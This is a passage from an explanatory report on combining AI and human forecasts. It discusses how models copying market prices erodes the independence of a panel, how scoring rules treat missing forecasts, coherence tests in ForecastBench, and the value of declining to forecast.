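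Copying the market price makes a panel of models less useful even when it makes each model more accurate. Suppose the price and three models' own estimates each have a mean squared error of 0.04 against the true probabilities, and the four errors are independent. If each model moves three quarters of the way from its own estimate to the price, its error falls to 0.025. But averaging the three forecasts only lowers the error to 0.023, because they all contain the same market error. If the models forecast without seeing the price and the overseer averages all four numbers, the error is 0.010.

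Copying also makes the panel look more certain than it is. If three models copy a market price of 0.70, an overseer who mistakes their agreement for independent support might extremize their average to 0.81, although the panel has added no information to the market price. Adding that price to the pool as another member would count it again. Like Tiwari and colleagues' finding, this is a reason to collect the models' forecasts before showing them the price.

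Models that can search the web may copy the market price even if the prompt leaves it out. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system did as well as the market at forecasting US interest-rate decisions. In explaining one forecast, the system wrote that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. To prevent this kind of copying, Metaculus's original bot tournament required bots to forecast before the crowd's prediction was published.

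Forecasters can also share an error without copying anyone. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. Averaging human and AI forecasts would not have corrected a mistake that both made.

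### Gaps over time in human tournaments

The Good Judgment Project, the best-known human precedent, competed from 2011 in a forecasting tournament funded by IARPA, the US intelligence services' research agency. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, reports that teams consistently beat individuals in its randomised experiments. Those teams could discuss questions, so their advantage did not come from averaging alone.

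Forecasts in such tournaments can be missing for part of the time a question is open, because people join late or stop updating. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes how the company's public website handles this, although the original tournament may have used other rules. The site carries each forecast forward until the forecaster changes it, scores every day with an active forecast, and averages the daily scores. Days before the first forecast are not scored.

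This rule rewards waiting. Suppose two people both think an event has a probability of 0.60 for 50 days and 0.95 for the next 50, and then it happens. One posts these forecasts from the first day and gets an average Brier score of 0.081. The other posts nothing until day 51 and gets 0.0025. (The site also counts the squared error for "no", which doubles both scores.) The early forecast was more useful to anyone who had to act in the first 50 days.

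Carrying forecasts forward fills each person's later gaps with their last forecast. That is a better guess than 0.5 or the crowd's average if little has changed, but it mixes current forecasts with old ones. In FutureEval, Metaculus avoids both the gaps and the mixing by scoring only the forecasts that stand at one moment, and its public crowd forecast gives recent forecasts more weight. An overseer of AI models can get current forecasts by asking all the models again.

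### Linked questions and useful silence

Tournaments show little about coherence because they rarely ask logically linked questions. The options of a multiple-choice question are an exception, and normalising their median probabilities makes the medians sum to 1. Otherwise each question is scored separately, so a team could give "A and B" a higher probability than B without losing points for the contradiction.

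The first version of ForecastBench was an exception. Half of its 1,000 questions for models combined two other questions, and models had to forecast all four combinations of outcomes, such as both events happening or only the first. They also forecast the two events separately, so their answers covered the atoms and basic events that a coherence check needs. Karger and colleagues report that the models were significantly less accurate on the combined questions, but they measured accuracy with the Brier score, which does not show whether the four answers summed to 1.

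The comparison with human forecasters suggests that incoherence may have hurt the models' scores. No human forecast the combinations, so Karger and colleagues calculated them from each group's separate forecasts, assuming that the events were independent, which always produces coherent forecasts. With combinations included, superforecasters scored 0.076 and the best model 0.130. That gap of 0.054 compares with 0.026 on ordinary questions. Part of the wider gap could come from contradictions among the models' answers, or equally from misjudging how the events were related. Later descriptions of ForecastBench's question sets mention no combinations.

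Conditional questions, such as the chance of a recession if a certain party wins an election, would test coherence similarly. Alexander reports that the institute found AI systems significantly worse at these about a year ago and is preparing a new benchmark. Developers already offer such forecasts as a feature, so overseers may rely on them before anyone has measured how consistent they are with the same systems' ordinary forecasts.

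There is even less evidence on the value of skipping questions, because none of these tournaments rewards a forecaster for recognising that it has nothing to add. FutureEval scores a missing forecast as zero, ForecastBench fills one in, and Good Judgment Open leaves it unscored, whether the forecaster declined or its software crashed. The superforecaster study may come closest to a test. Karger and colleagues assigned 20 random questions to each of 39 people and let them answer others if they wished. The assignments account for about four forecasts on each of the 200 questions, but the average was about eight, so roughly half probably came from people who chose the question. Comparing assigned with chosen forecasts on the same questions would show whether people volunteer where they know more, and whether a pool of volunteers beats a pool of everyone.
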